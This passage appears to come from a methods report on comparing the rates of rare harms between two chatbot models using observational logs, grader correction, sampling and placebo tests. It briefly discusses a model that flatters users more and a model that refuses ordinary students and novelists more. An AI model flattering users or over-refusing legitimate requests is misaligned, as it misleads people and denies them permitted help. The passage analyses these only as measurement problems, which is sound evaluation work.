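Two messages can have nearly the same embedding and carry different risks. Kireyev's matching paired a request to "say something bad" while cursing at neighbours with a request to "say something harmful" while destroying someone's house. Their similarity is 0.90, where 1 means identical. The match may be good enough for studying whether users leave after a refusal, but it looks poor for studying violence.

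Embeddings can also miss important details in long messages. Veitch and colleagues kept only the first 128 word pieces of each Reddit comment. If a chatbot user pastes in a long document and puts the request at the end, truncating the message this way removes the request. Even if the whole message is embedded, one sentence saying that the user has stopped taking medication may hardly affect the embedding of a long message about meal plans.

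Sometimes the text doesn't contain the missing information. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) notes that a propensity score estimated from text in place of a hidden confounder is generally biased. Suppose a classifier applied to the first messages in the running example catches 60% of acute crises without false alarms. Weighting on its label lowers A's rate from 67 to 58.4, but the correct rate is 52, and B still looks 8% less harmful than A. If people had also become more open by B's month, so that the classifier caught 90% of B's crises, A's rate would be 62.7, and weighting would remove only half as much of the error.

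Partial adjustment is often still worth doing. When Veitch and colleagues made part of the confounding impossible to infer from the text, the adjusted estimates got worse but still beat the unadjusted ones. But that isn't guaranteed. In the crisis example, B's rate was 1.85 times A's before weighting and 0.80 times A's after weighting by topic, while the true ratio was 1.03. Weighting moved the estimate much closer to the truth but wrongly put B's rate below A's.

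### Choosing covariates by their relation to harm

A covariate can be necessary for removing confounding even if it barely helps predict which log a conversation came from. In the crisis example, adding a flag for acute crises would raise the score model's AUC only from 0.600 to 0.601. An analyst who chose covariates by how well they predicted the log would leave the flag out, and A's estimated rate would be off by 15 per 100,000.

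Veitch and colleagues prove that an embedding can keep only the information that helps predict both the treatment and the outcome and still remove the confounding, provided the full text was enough to do so. Roberts and colleagues warn that adjusting for text related to the outcome only through the treatment can amplify the bias from confounders that remain hidden. This adjustment removes harmless differences between the groups, so the hidden confounder accounts for more of the difference that remains.

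It is better to choose covariates by looking at the harms first. About 111 of A's 200 harms in sensitive conversations came from acute crises, which make up only a ninth of those conversations. Anyone who read a few dozen of the harmful conversations would notice how many involved acute crises. To avoid choosing covariates that produce a convenient result, the analyst can read harms from a month of A's log before the comparison period, then write down which features of the first message to record. Experts on the relevant harm, such as self-harm or fraud, should add to that list. Mozer and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where no field records a patient's frailty but doctors' notes contain phrases such as "wheelchair bound".

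Comparing people with themselves, by keeping only those who used both models, can also help. Anything that stays the same from one month to the next, such as a person's profession, then can't confound the comparison, but something that changes, such as whether the person is in a crisis, still can. Everyone also has a month more experience with the product by the time they use B, and the comparison omits both the people who gave up on A and the newcomers B attracted.

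### Refusals as a natural experiment

RAW, Kireyev's study of whether refusals drive users away, is the most thorough attempt so far to justify this kind of adjustment on chatbot logs. Its argument relies on the randomness in a chatbot's choice of words. If two prompts are identical, it is effectively random which one the model refuses.

The logs come from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some of the 15 models appear in more than one set of conversations, so there are 19 pairs of model and conversation set. Each conversation has 1,025 covariates, made up of the 1,024 numbers in the first message's embedding and a moderation score. The analysis keeps only first messages with a moderation score above 0.01, because models rarely refuse the others. A language model labelled each first reply as a refusal or not, and a second classifier labelled the replies that the language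 model couldn't process.

Kireyev included a combination in the main results if it had at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100 among those refusals, and a 95% confidence interval no wider than 12 percentage points. Thirteen combinations met these criteria. The table gives effects in percentage points. Its "risky" traffic is a sample that deliberately includes many messages with high moderation scores.

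| Model | Traffic | Refusals | Effect on the chance of another message | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | 884 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | 5,943 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 600 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | 2,311 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | 540 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
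| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 537 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | 766 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | 898 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | 1,952 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | 978 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | 2,994 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | 1,226 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
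| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | 2,613 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Refusals drove users away in seven of the thirteen models, and in the other six the interval includes zero. Four intervals are wider than 12 points because Kireyev applied the admission rule before accounting for repeated conversations by the same user. Llama-13b, which shows no effect, is the only model in the table not trained as a chat assistant.

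The users matter as much as the model. The same version of GPT-4o, behind the same interface, lost 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in risky traffic. The positive figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to come from unusually persistent users. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were empty, which makes the model try again, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the request. When Kireyev matched near-duplicate prompts only across different users, the estimate fell from +7.0 to +1.9. For GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023, the same restriction lowered the estimate from −11.9 to −27.6. The cross-user pairs were less alike in wording, so these figures aren't fully comparable, but they suggest that a prompt's text doesn't capture everything relevant about its sender.

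Kireyev lists several limits. The embedding might miss a feature of the prompt, such as its style or a sign that the user is trying to get past the model's safeguards, that influences whether the model refuses and also predicts whether the user will stay. For six of the thirteen results, such a feature would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the finding. The study covers only English, only the first reply, and platforms that attract enthusiasts. LMSYS users could adjust how random the model's answers were, and the data don't include their settings. Refusals also vary in their effect, which for GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 was −16.6 points for short refusals and −9.6 for long ones. The labels contain errors too. The two classifiers agreed on 89% of first replies, and when only the second was used, the effect for Vicuna-13b shrank to −1.8 and its interval included zero.

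Another weakness of the outcome is that a user who leaves a refused conversation and pastes the same prompt into a new one counts as having left, though the chatbot hasn't lost that user. In the three largest risky samples, 77% to 84% of the matched pairs came from the same internet address.

### Why the argument doesn't transfer to two models in two periods

In RAW, a user's circumstances can affect whether the model refuses only through the text it receives, so a desperate person and a curious one who type the same sentence are equally likely to be refused. Desperation affects whether a user continues, but the data don't need to include it, because among identical prompts it is unrelated to who gets refused. The covariates only have to capture the features of the text that affect whether the model refuses.

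After a complete switch, the date determines which model answers, so any change in the users between the two months can confound the comparison, even if it doesn't affect their wording. Suppose many people in both months send exactly the same first message, "I can't do this any more". One in nine of them is in acute crisis in A's month and one in eighteen in B's month, and the harm rates are the same as before. For this message, the logs will contain 200 harms per 100,000 for A and 160 for B. B will look safer, although A would have caused only 150 per 100,000 among the people who sent the message in B's month. Matching exactly on the text therefore gives the same wrong answer as matching on the topic.

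Kireyev could also adjust for the date, which an analyst comparing A with B can't do. GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of risky first messages in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024, yet adding the date to the covariates changed the estimated effect by only about 0.1 percentage points. The combination closest to the situation of A and B was Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of risky prompts and did so predictably. It failed the admission rules because so little of the variation was random, and in a complete switch none of the variation is random.

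The argument does transfer if the analyst counts only harms that a grader can identify in the first reply. Given everything A received, including its standing instructions and any stored notes about the user, its chance of writing dangerous instructions doesn't depend on who sent the message or in which month. If the analyst has all of that input, hidden traits stop mattering, and the remaining difficulty is finding old messages close enough to the new ones. This count excludes harms that build up over a conversation. In most of the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, the risk grew from one exchange to the next. The user's later messages depend on the same intent and vulnerability that the log didn't record.

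## Counting rare harms the same way in both logs

Even with perfect weights, the comparison will be wrong if harms were counted differently in the two logs, because weighting doesn't change which of A's conversations count as harmful. Rare harms are especially sensitive to such differences. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that for events this rare, "even small differences in how we measure them" can change the reported numbers significantly.

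### Where the counts come from

| Source | What it misses | What can change between A's month and B's |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Harms that users don't notice or don't mind | Publicity; a more visible report button |
| Automated grader | Harms that its instructions don't cover | The grading model, its prompt or its threshold |
| Human review | Conversations that nobody selects for review | Staff, guidelines or the selection rule |
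| Incident files | Cases that nobody has to report | Laws, company policy or the reporting form |

User reports respond strongly to publicity. In 2017, New Zealand's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients on the antidepressant venlafaxine to a new generic version, much as a developer moves everyone from A to B. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that adverse reaction reports averaged 6 per month before any media coverage and 79 per month in late 2018, while television news was running stories about the switch. Worry may have caused real symptoms in some of the patients behind the extra reports, but a change in the drug probably doesn't explain the timing. Drug researchers call the effect of attention on reporting notoriety bias. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* adds that the US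 database of such reports has no reliable count of the people who took each drug, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

Users also don't report harms they enjoy. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got thumbs-up ratings more often than average. If B flatters people more than A did, complaints could fall while this kind of harm rises.

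The number of incidents on file depends on reporting rules and forms. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of online child sexual exploitation in the US, counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and those contained no actionable information. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, attributes months of public misunderstanding to one ambiguous checkbox on the reporting form, which did not distinguish known images found in training data from newly generated ones. Reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025 after a new law expanded the duty to report. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* gives 75,027 reports for the first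 half of 2025, but several of them may concern the same user or image, so the total doesn't show how many users or images were involved.

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that data collected for monitoring or compliance isn't automatically valid for comparing systems. Their main example is driverless cars, where crash counts depend partly on which crashes a company has to report. User reports and incident files still help uncover kinds of harm that nobody had thought to look for. But to compare systems, the analyst should regrade the stored conversations.

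### One frozen grader for both logs

The main rule is to run the same grader on both logs after the fact. The analyst fixes the grading model, prompt, settings and threshold, shuffles the two logs together, and grades them in one batch. Flags that A's safety filters raised at the time don't count as grades, because the filters may have changed since. OpenAI cautions that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones as its tools evolve. A developer that still has the old text can avoid this problem by running the new grader on it.

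The grader should also receive the same kind of information about conversations in both logs. If the company shortens stored conversations after 30 days, A's log will contain less text than B's, and the same grader will find fewer of A's harms.

Blinding means removing the model's name, the date and anything else that identifies the source. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives some evidence that this can work. It used a judge from the same company as one of the four models being graded, without telling the judge which model had produced which answer. The judge's net error was almost the same for its own company's model as for the other three. Blinding is never complete, though, because a grader may recognise a model's style.

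Human reviewers need blinding too, because seeing the automated grader's verdict pulls their answers towards it and makes the grader look more accurate than it is. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), raters saw neither the automated judge's verdict nor the method behind each response. Human labels are also imperfect, so a written definition of harm and a rule for settling disagreements are worthwhile. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

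### What grader error does to the ratio

A frozen grader still makes mistakes. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless ones that it flags. If the true harm rate is r, the grader will report

apparent rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

In the running example, A's true rate on B's traffic is 67 per 100,000 and B's is 53.6. The next table shows what several graders would report, in flags per 100,000 conversations.

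| Grading of A's log | Grading of B's log | A's apparent rate | B's apparent rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect | 67.0 | 53.6 | 0.80 |
| Catches 80%, f = 50 per 100,000 | The same | 103.6 | 92.9 | 0.90 |
| Catches 80%, no false flags | Catches 95%, no false flags | 53.6 | 50.9 | 0.95 |
| Catches 80%, f = 50 per 100,000 | Catches 80%, f = 60 per 100,000 | 103.6 | 102.8 | 0.99 |

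In the second row, the grader is equally accurate on both logs and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 2,000, yet the ratio shows only half of B's improvement because harms are so rare that nearly half of A's flags are false. When the grader's error rates are the same on both logs, false flags distort the ratio of the two harm rates but cancel out of the difference between them. Missed harms do the opposite, so it is useful to report both the ratio and the difference.

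In the third row, B looks worse because its count includes harms that the older version of the grader would have missed. In the last row, ten extra false flags per 100,000 hide almost all of B's improvement.

Grader errors that depend only on the kind of conversation are less of a problem than errors that depend on which model wrote the reply, which weighting can't remove. If the grader raises more false flags in sensitive conversations, it does so in both logs, and weighting gives both logs the same share of those conversations.

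### When a new style hides or mimics harm

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether style alone could change the label a safety grader gives a response. They took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news and stories. Human annotators labeled the rewritten versions almost exactly as they had the originals. But HarmBench's grader missed 12% of the harmful originals and 36% of the harmful stories. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%. LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer harms in the stories but wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12% of the harmless originals. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 harmful examples, so the 24-point rise for HarmBench's grader represents 12 responses.

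Suppose model B tends to tell stories and model A doesn't, and the grader misses harms at the rates found in HarmBench. After people discard the false flags, A's measured rate is 0.88 × 67 = 59.0 and B's is 0.64 × 53.6 = 34.3. Harm appears to be 42% lower with B than with A, more than twice the true reduction of 20%.

Apologies can have a similar effect. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) used 11 language models from 2023 and 2024 as judges. Each compared a response with a copy that began with an apology for being unable to answer but was otherwise identical, and so equally harmful. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding the apology had a smaller effect, up to 15 percentage points. Judges that agreed more with humans weren't necessarily more robust, and using a panel of several judges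 reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Newer graders may be less affected by style, and an analyst can test whether they are. A language model can rewrite harmful conversations from A's log in B's style, and people can confirm that the rewritten versions are still harmful. If the grader misses more of the rewritten versions than the originals, its errors depend on style, and the two logs need separate corrections.

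### Correcting the rate with human labels

No amount of automated grading can solve this without human labels. Frauen and colleagues point out that having a biased judge grade more examples only makes the biased answer more precise.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It solves the formula above for the true rate:

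r = (apparent rate − f)/(s − f)

For A, this gives (103.6 − 50)/(0.80 − 0.0005), or 67 per 100,000. The analyst estimates s and f by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels. Lee and colleagues' confidence intervals account for the uncertainty in both estimates.

For rare harms, that uncertainty can be large. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless conversations and find that the grader wrongly flagged five. The estimate of f is 50 per 100,000, but the 95% interval runs from 16 to 117. A's corrected rate could then be anywhere from below zero to 109 per 100,000. Negative corrected rates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating one error rate on a set of film recommendations, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

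Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine a few human labels with many automated ones. People label a random sample from the log, and the analyst calculates

estimate = harm rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the whole log − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 10,000 of B's conversations and find 7 harms, or 70 per 100,000. The grader flags 13 of the same conversations, or 130 per 100,000, but only 92.9 per 100,000 in B's whole log. The sample happened to contain a higher share of flagged conversations than the whole log, so the estimate should be lower than 70. With λ = 0.46, it is 70 + 0.46 × (92.9 − 130) = 52.9 per 100,000.

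The number λ controls how much the grader's verdicts affect the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. A formula in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) implies that the most precise choice for rare harms is roughly the share of flags that are correct, here 0.46. If the grader is useless, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. But the labelled conversations have to represent the log. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of this method used in AI evaluation also assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, so reviewers can't simply follow up whatever looks interesting. For A's log, the calculation also has to include the weights that match it to B's traffic.

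Each model needs its own human labels. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, where the better one was ahead by 4.8 percentage points. The grader was much less accurate on that model's answers, and its raw verdicts put the model 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put it ahead, but overstated the lead at 14.9 points.

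Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model, and the difference between the two values, as a warning of this problem. These figures are less informative for rare harms. In the running example, s − f is 0.7995, which looks reassuring, and the ten extra false flags that hid B's improvement would lower it by only 0.0001. It is better to report false flags per 100,000 conversations and the share of flags that people confirm.

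### Choosing which conversations people read

When human labels are limited, the choice of which conversations to label can matter more than the correction formula. The grader in the running example would flag about 232 of B's 250,000 conversations. Of those, 107 are harmful, and the grader would miss another 27 harms. Suppose 20 of those 27 are among the 2,500 unflagged conversations that the grader scores as riskiest. The next table shows how precisely 10,000 human labels would then measure B's harm rate of 53.6 per 100,000, assuming the labels are correct.

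| Use of the 10,000 labels | Standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Random sample, grader ignored | 23 |
| Random sample with the Rogan–Gladen correction | 30 |
| Random sample with prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 24 |
| Random sample with prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.46 | 18 |
| All flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest | 10 |
| All flagged, the next 2,500 by score, and a random sample of the rest | 6 |

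Reading all the flagged conversations removes every false flag and leaves only the missed harms to estimate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly recommends first using the grader's scores to organise a simple human sample, then adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

In this design, called stratified sampling, the analyst divides the log into groups, samples some more heavily than others, and weights each labelled conversation by one over its chance of selection. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find harm to pregnant women in police crash reports, sampled heavily where the model gave probabilities between 0.30 and 0.95, because most of its errors were there. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested graders that look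 for faults in AI agents' test runs. They froze the graders before the final test, aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged runs from each benchmark, and reweighted the results.

Sensitivity remains difficult to measure. In their study it ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the fault and the grading model, so a figure for one kind of harm is little help in estimating another. They calculated that a usable estimate requires about 100 confirmed cases and found it hard to collect that many even with stratified sampling. At B's harm rate, people would have to read about 187,000 random conversations to find 100 harms. Comparing A and B doesn't always require knowing the sensitivity. Once people have discarded the false flags, the ratio is correct as long as the grader misses the same share of harms in both logs, whatever that share is.

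In A's log, a reviewed conversation's total weight is its review weight times the weight that matches A's log to B's traffic. If people read one in 100 of A's unflagged conversations, a sensitive conversation has a total weight of 100 × 0.75 = 75, and finding one missed harm there raises A's estimated rate by 30 per 100,000. An ordinary conversation has a total weight of 19. Reading sensitive conversations about four times as often as ordinary ones would make their total weights roughly equal.

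### Intervals for a handful of harms

The usual interval, an estimate plus or minus two standard errors, works poorly for small counts and can extend below zero. An exact Poisson interval contains the expected counts that are compatible with the number of harms observed. Its lower end is the expected count that would produce that many harms or more only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the expected count that would produce that many or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

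| Harms observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 134 | 112 to 159 |

One can compare two small harm counts from equally large logs by calculating how often chance alone would split them at least as unevenly. If A and B are equally harmful, each harm is equally likely to come from either log, like a coin toss. If there were nine harms under A and three under B, the comparison is with twelve tosses of a fair coin, which split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. The counts are therefore only weak evidence that B's rate is lower than A's.

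When n conversations show no harms, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit of 3/n on the harm rate. If the true rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no harms would be about 5%. (The table's limit of 3.7 is higher than 3 because it allows 2.5% at each end.) If the grader catches only a share s of harms, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). Mohl and colleagues' sample sizes follow the same pattern. To rule out a fault rate above 5% after finding no faults, they would need about 75 runs graded by people who catch 80% of faults, or 120 graded by a model that catches half.

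The rule also shows a weakness in the best design above. The design's last step is a random sample of 7,268 low-scoring conversations, and reviewers will find no harm in that sample about four times out of five. The rule of three then allows up to 41 harms per 100,000 conversations in that part of the log, or about 100 missed harms, compared with 134 in B's whole log. If reviewers do find a harm in the sample, it counts as 34 harms in the estimate.

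A few heavily weighted harms in A's log cause the same problem. We can measure it by calculating the effective sample size of the harms alone. In the basic example, A's 290 harms are equivalent to about 242 equally weighted ones. In the example with agentic tasks, if one of A's 100 agentic tasks caused harm, that harm would have a weight of 125, and A's 291 harms would be equivalent to about five. As a rough guide, A's rate could then be anywhere from a third of the estimate to more than twice the estimate. The analyst should report the effective number of harms and the largest share of A's rate that comes from a single conversation, which is 43% here.

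### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose a serious harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations under A, and the developer hopes that B has halved the rate. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each log needs about

n = 7.85 × (r_A + r_B)/(r_A − r_B)² = 7.85 × 0.000015/0.000005² ≈ 4.7 million conversations

The number 7.85 comes from the chosen chance of detection and significance level. On average, A's log would contain 47 harms and B's 24. Imperfect grading and repeat users raise the requirement:

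| Situation | Conversations needed in each log |
|---|---|
| Perfect grading | 4.7 million |
| Grader catches 80%; people discard the false flags | 5.9 million |
| The same, with the correlation between users' conversations from the earlier example | 11.5 million |
| Grader catches 80%; 50 false flags per 100,000 remain | 500 million |

In the second row, people would have to read about 3,000 flagged conversations from each log, but each log would then need roughly 490 million fewer conversations than if the false flags were left in. Uneven weights on A's log increase all of these numbers. For other combinations of human and automated labels, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives sample-size formulas, which reduce to the ordinary ones when the automated labels carry no information.

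A large chatbot may receive enough traffic for such a comparison, but many other products don't. A smaller developer could count a more common event instead, such as any reply that discusses a method of self-harm. Lin and colleagues warn against treating an event that is easy to record as a direct measure of safety. B might discuss methods less often because it refuses more students and novelists, while still giving dangerous answers to people in a crisis as often as A did. Before relying on the more common event, the developer should check in older logs that its rate has risen and fallen with the rate of the serious harm.

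## Changes over time, placebo tests and sensitivity analysis

Even with perfect grading, A's log would still be a month older than B's. The score model can't include the date, because the date identifies which log each conversation came from, and every conversation in A's log would get a weight of 0. Weighting on the hour or weekday works because both months include every hour and weekday. Weighting on the season would require a log of A from the same time of year, which would be a year old.

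### What changes along with the model

| Change | How it can affect the harm rate | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The same model becomes more or less cautious | Each version, if the developer keeps a history |
| Safety filters | A stricter filter blocks replies that would have counted as harmful | Sometimes only the replies that got through |
| New features | Memory or web search gives the model more to work with | Usually whether the feature was on |
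| Silent model updates | A different model answers under the same name | The exact version for the developer, often only the name for outsiders |
| News and seasons | Different people write, or the same people write in a different state of mind | The topic |
| User learning | People share ways past the safeguards, or learn which answers to distrust | Tricks that somebody has already identified |
| Privacy settings | Some users' conversations leave the log | Nothing about the conversations that left |

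Some of these changes only alter the mix of requests, and weighting on topic can partly correct for that. Others alter what A would have done with the same request, which is outcome drift.

A developer can sometimes correct for a little of the drift afterwards. If a filter became stricter on the day of the switch, engineers can run the new filter on A's stored replies to see which ones it would have blocked, but they can't find out what users would have written after a block.

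### How much rates move under one model

Williams and colleagues looked at weekly misbehaviour rates during three OpenAI deployments: GPT-5 from August to November 2025, GPT-5.1 until December, and GPT-5.2 until the end of January 2026. They left out weeks with less than half the usual number of conversations. They expressed every change as a factor, so a doubling and a halving both count as 2. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next, but above the 75th percentile the changes between deployments were larger.

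Some of the variation within deployments may come from the system-prompt updates that Williams and colleagues warn about. This is only partly reassuring for a comparison of A and B, because an analyst with no record of such updates would attribute their effects to the model. Chance probably contributed too. The sample from GPT-5's deployment contains about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks. If they were spread evenly, a category with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week, and its weekly rate would vary a lot even if nothing had changed.

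Refusals are much more common, so chance matters less for them. In the largest sets of conversations that Kireyev used, the overall refusal rate tripled within the collection window. At least 99.7% of the conversations in each set came from a single version of the model, and nearly all used the same sampling settings. The increase could have come from riskier requests or from a change in the system around the model. Either way, comparing the raw rates at the start and end of the window would have made the model look much more cautious, even though it was the same model.

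### Designs that separate the model from the date

The simplest improvement is to use only A's most recent traffic. Williams and colleagues used long windows, which cover more kinds of conversation and smooth out seasonal changes, but later concluded that recent traffic might have given better forecasts. A short window helps if drift is gradual. Suppose A's harm rate on comparable traffic falls by 1% a week. Comparing the four weeks before the switch with the four weeks after gives an error of about 4%, while comparing one week with one week gives about 1%. But the shorter windows contain a quarter of the harms. In the running example, the interval around the ratio of 0.80 would widen from 0.65–0.99 to about 0.52–1.22, a large loss of precision for removing three percentage points of bias. Short windows also don't correct for a filter that changed on the day of the switch.

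A staggered rollout is more useful than switching every user at once. Suppose Canada gets B in March and Australia keeps A until April. Both models are running in March, so the date no longer determines the model, and the analyst can compare the change in Canada's harm rate with the change in Australia's over the same weeks. This assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without B. An exam season or a scandal in one country would violate that assumption.

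The order of the rollout also matters. If the developer starts with the country where A had its worst month, the harm rate there would probably have fallen even without the switch. Letting keen users opt in early brings back the problem of users choosing their model. Randomizing the order avoids both problems, although with only a few countries the groups can still differ greatly by chance. In later waves, the countries that switch should be compared with countries that still have A, because B's harm rate may still be changing in countries that switched earlier.

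If every country switches at once, another product that stays on A may provide the comparison. This is a difference-in-differences design. Suppose the company's business chatbot keeps A, and its harm rate, after weighting to a constant mix of requests, falls from 30 to 24 per 100,000 between the two months. In the consumer app, A's weighted rate was 67 and B's rate is 53.6. There are two natural ways to apply the correction:

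Same absolute change: A would have caused 67 − 6 = 61, so B is less harmful by 7.4

Same proportional change: A would have caused 67 × 0.80 = 53.6, so B makes no difference

Analysts can't tell from the data which is right, so they have to choose one in advance in the plan and give a reason. A stricter filter that blocks a fifth of harmful replies in both products would change both harm rates by the same proportion. The correction also adds noise. If the business chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, its rates are based on 30 and 24 harms, and the interval around the corrected ratio of 1.00 runs from about 0.56 to 1.78.

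*Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) examines difference-in-differences as one of several ways to correct for hidden confounding, and stresses how much each depends on its assumptions. It calls the assumption that a control comparison has exactly the same bias as the main one "restrictive and probably unrealistic". The biases could differ here because business users may not follow the news or share jailbreaks the way consumers do. The switch could also affect the control, for example if people who dislike B start asking their workplace chatbot personal questions.

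An interrupted time series needs no second product. The analyst calculates A's weighted rate for many weeks or months before the switch, fits a trend and extends it into B's period. Suppose A's weighted rates in the last three months were 83, 75 and 67. The trend predicts 59 for the next month, so B's rate of 53.6 is an improvement of 5.4 per 100,000 instead of 13.4. This estimate assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the switch. It is also imprecise. If each monthly rate is about as uncertain as A's rate in the running example, the interval around the 5.4 runs from an improvement of 21 to a worsening of 10. Using more months makes the fitted line more precise, but the older months may follow a trend that no longer holds.

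### Placebo periods

The analyst can also test the method on a case where the right answer is known. A placebo test looks for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* notes, however, that researchers don't agree on an exact definition. For the switch, the natural placebo is to compare A with itself. The analyst treats April as the "new" log and March as the "old" one, applies the same covariates, weights and grader, and calculates the ratio. The model was the same in both months, so the true ratio is 1. If the estimate differs from 1, the difference comes from drift, missing covariates or chance.

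Several placebo comparisons can show how large the error usually is. Suppose seven months of A's log provide six comparisons of one month with the next, and their ratios typically differ from 1 by 12%. With 290 harms a month, chance alone would produce differences of about 8%. Variances add, so drift accounts for roughly 9%:

0.12² ≈ 0.08² + 0.09²

Adding this drift to the uncertainty in the main comparison widens the interval around 0.80 from 0.65–0.99 to about 0.61–1.05. The evidence that B is safer is then no longer statistically significant by the usual standard, although nobody has identified a specific confounder.

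Medical researchers make a similar correction using comparisons known to have no effect. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) reports that the paper introducing this correction used 37 such comparisons for one question and 67 for another. Six overlapping comparisons give only a rough idea of the spread of the errors. The correction assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, and it makes a real effect easier to miss.

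A single placebo test that finds nothing is weak evidence, because it may include too few harms to detect a difference. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to define a null result in advance. An analyst could require the whole 95% interval for the placebo ratio to lie between 0.9 and 1.1. With 290 harms in each month, even an estimate of exactly 1 has an interval from 0.85 to 1.18, so no estimate can pass. An estimate of 1 would need about 850 harms in each month to pass.

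Placebo months may also involve fewer changes than the month of a launch. Developers often release new features, prompts and filters together with a new model, and the publicity attracts new users. A placebo test on six ordinary months of A can't show the effect of those changes. A better placebo would be an earlier month in which the company ran a big advertising campaign or redesigned the app but kept the model. If the weighted comparison still gives a ratio near 1, with a narrow interval, the method deserves more confidence.

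### Outcomes the model cannot affect

A negative-control outcome is an event that the model can't influence but whose rate would respond to the same hidden changes as the harm rate. The table shows whether some candidates for a switch from A to B meet both conditions.

| Candidate | Can the switch affect it? | Does it respond to the same hidden changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for self-harm pictures in an image tool that didn't change | Probably not, unless people refused by B turn to it | To more people being in distress; not to a change in the chat filter |
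| Complaints about billing | Hardly | Hardly, so it will usually pass |
| Attempts to get past the chat safeguards | Yes, because users adapt to the model | Yes |

The image tool is the best of these, but people are tempted by measures like billing complaints, which are easy to count and almost certain to show no change. Bots and colleagues report a review of 184 papers with negative controls, in which 43.5% didn't specify the type of bias they were addressing and only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison.

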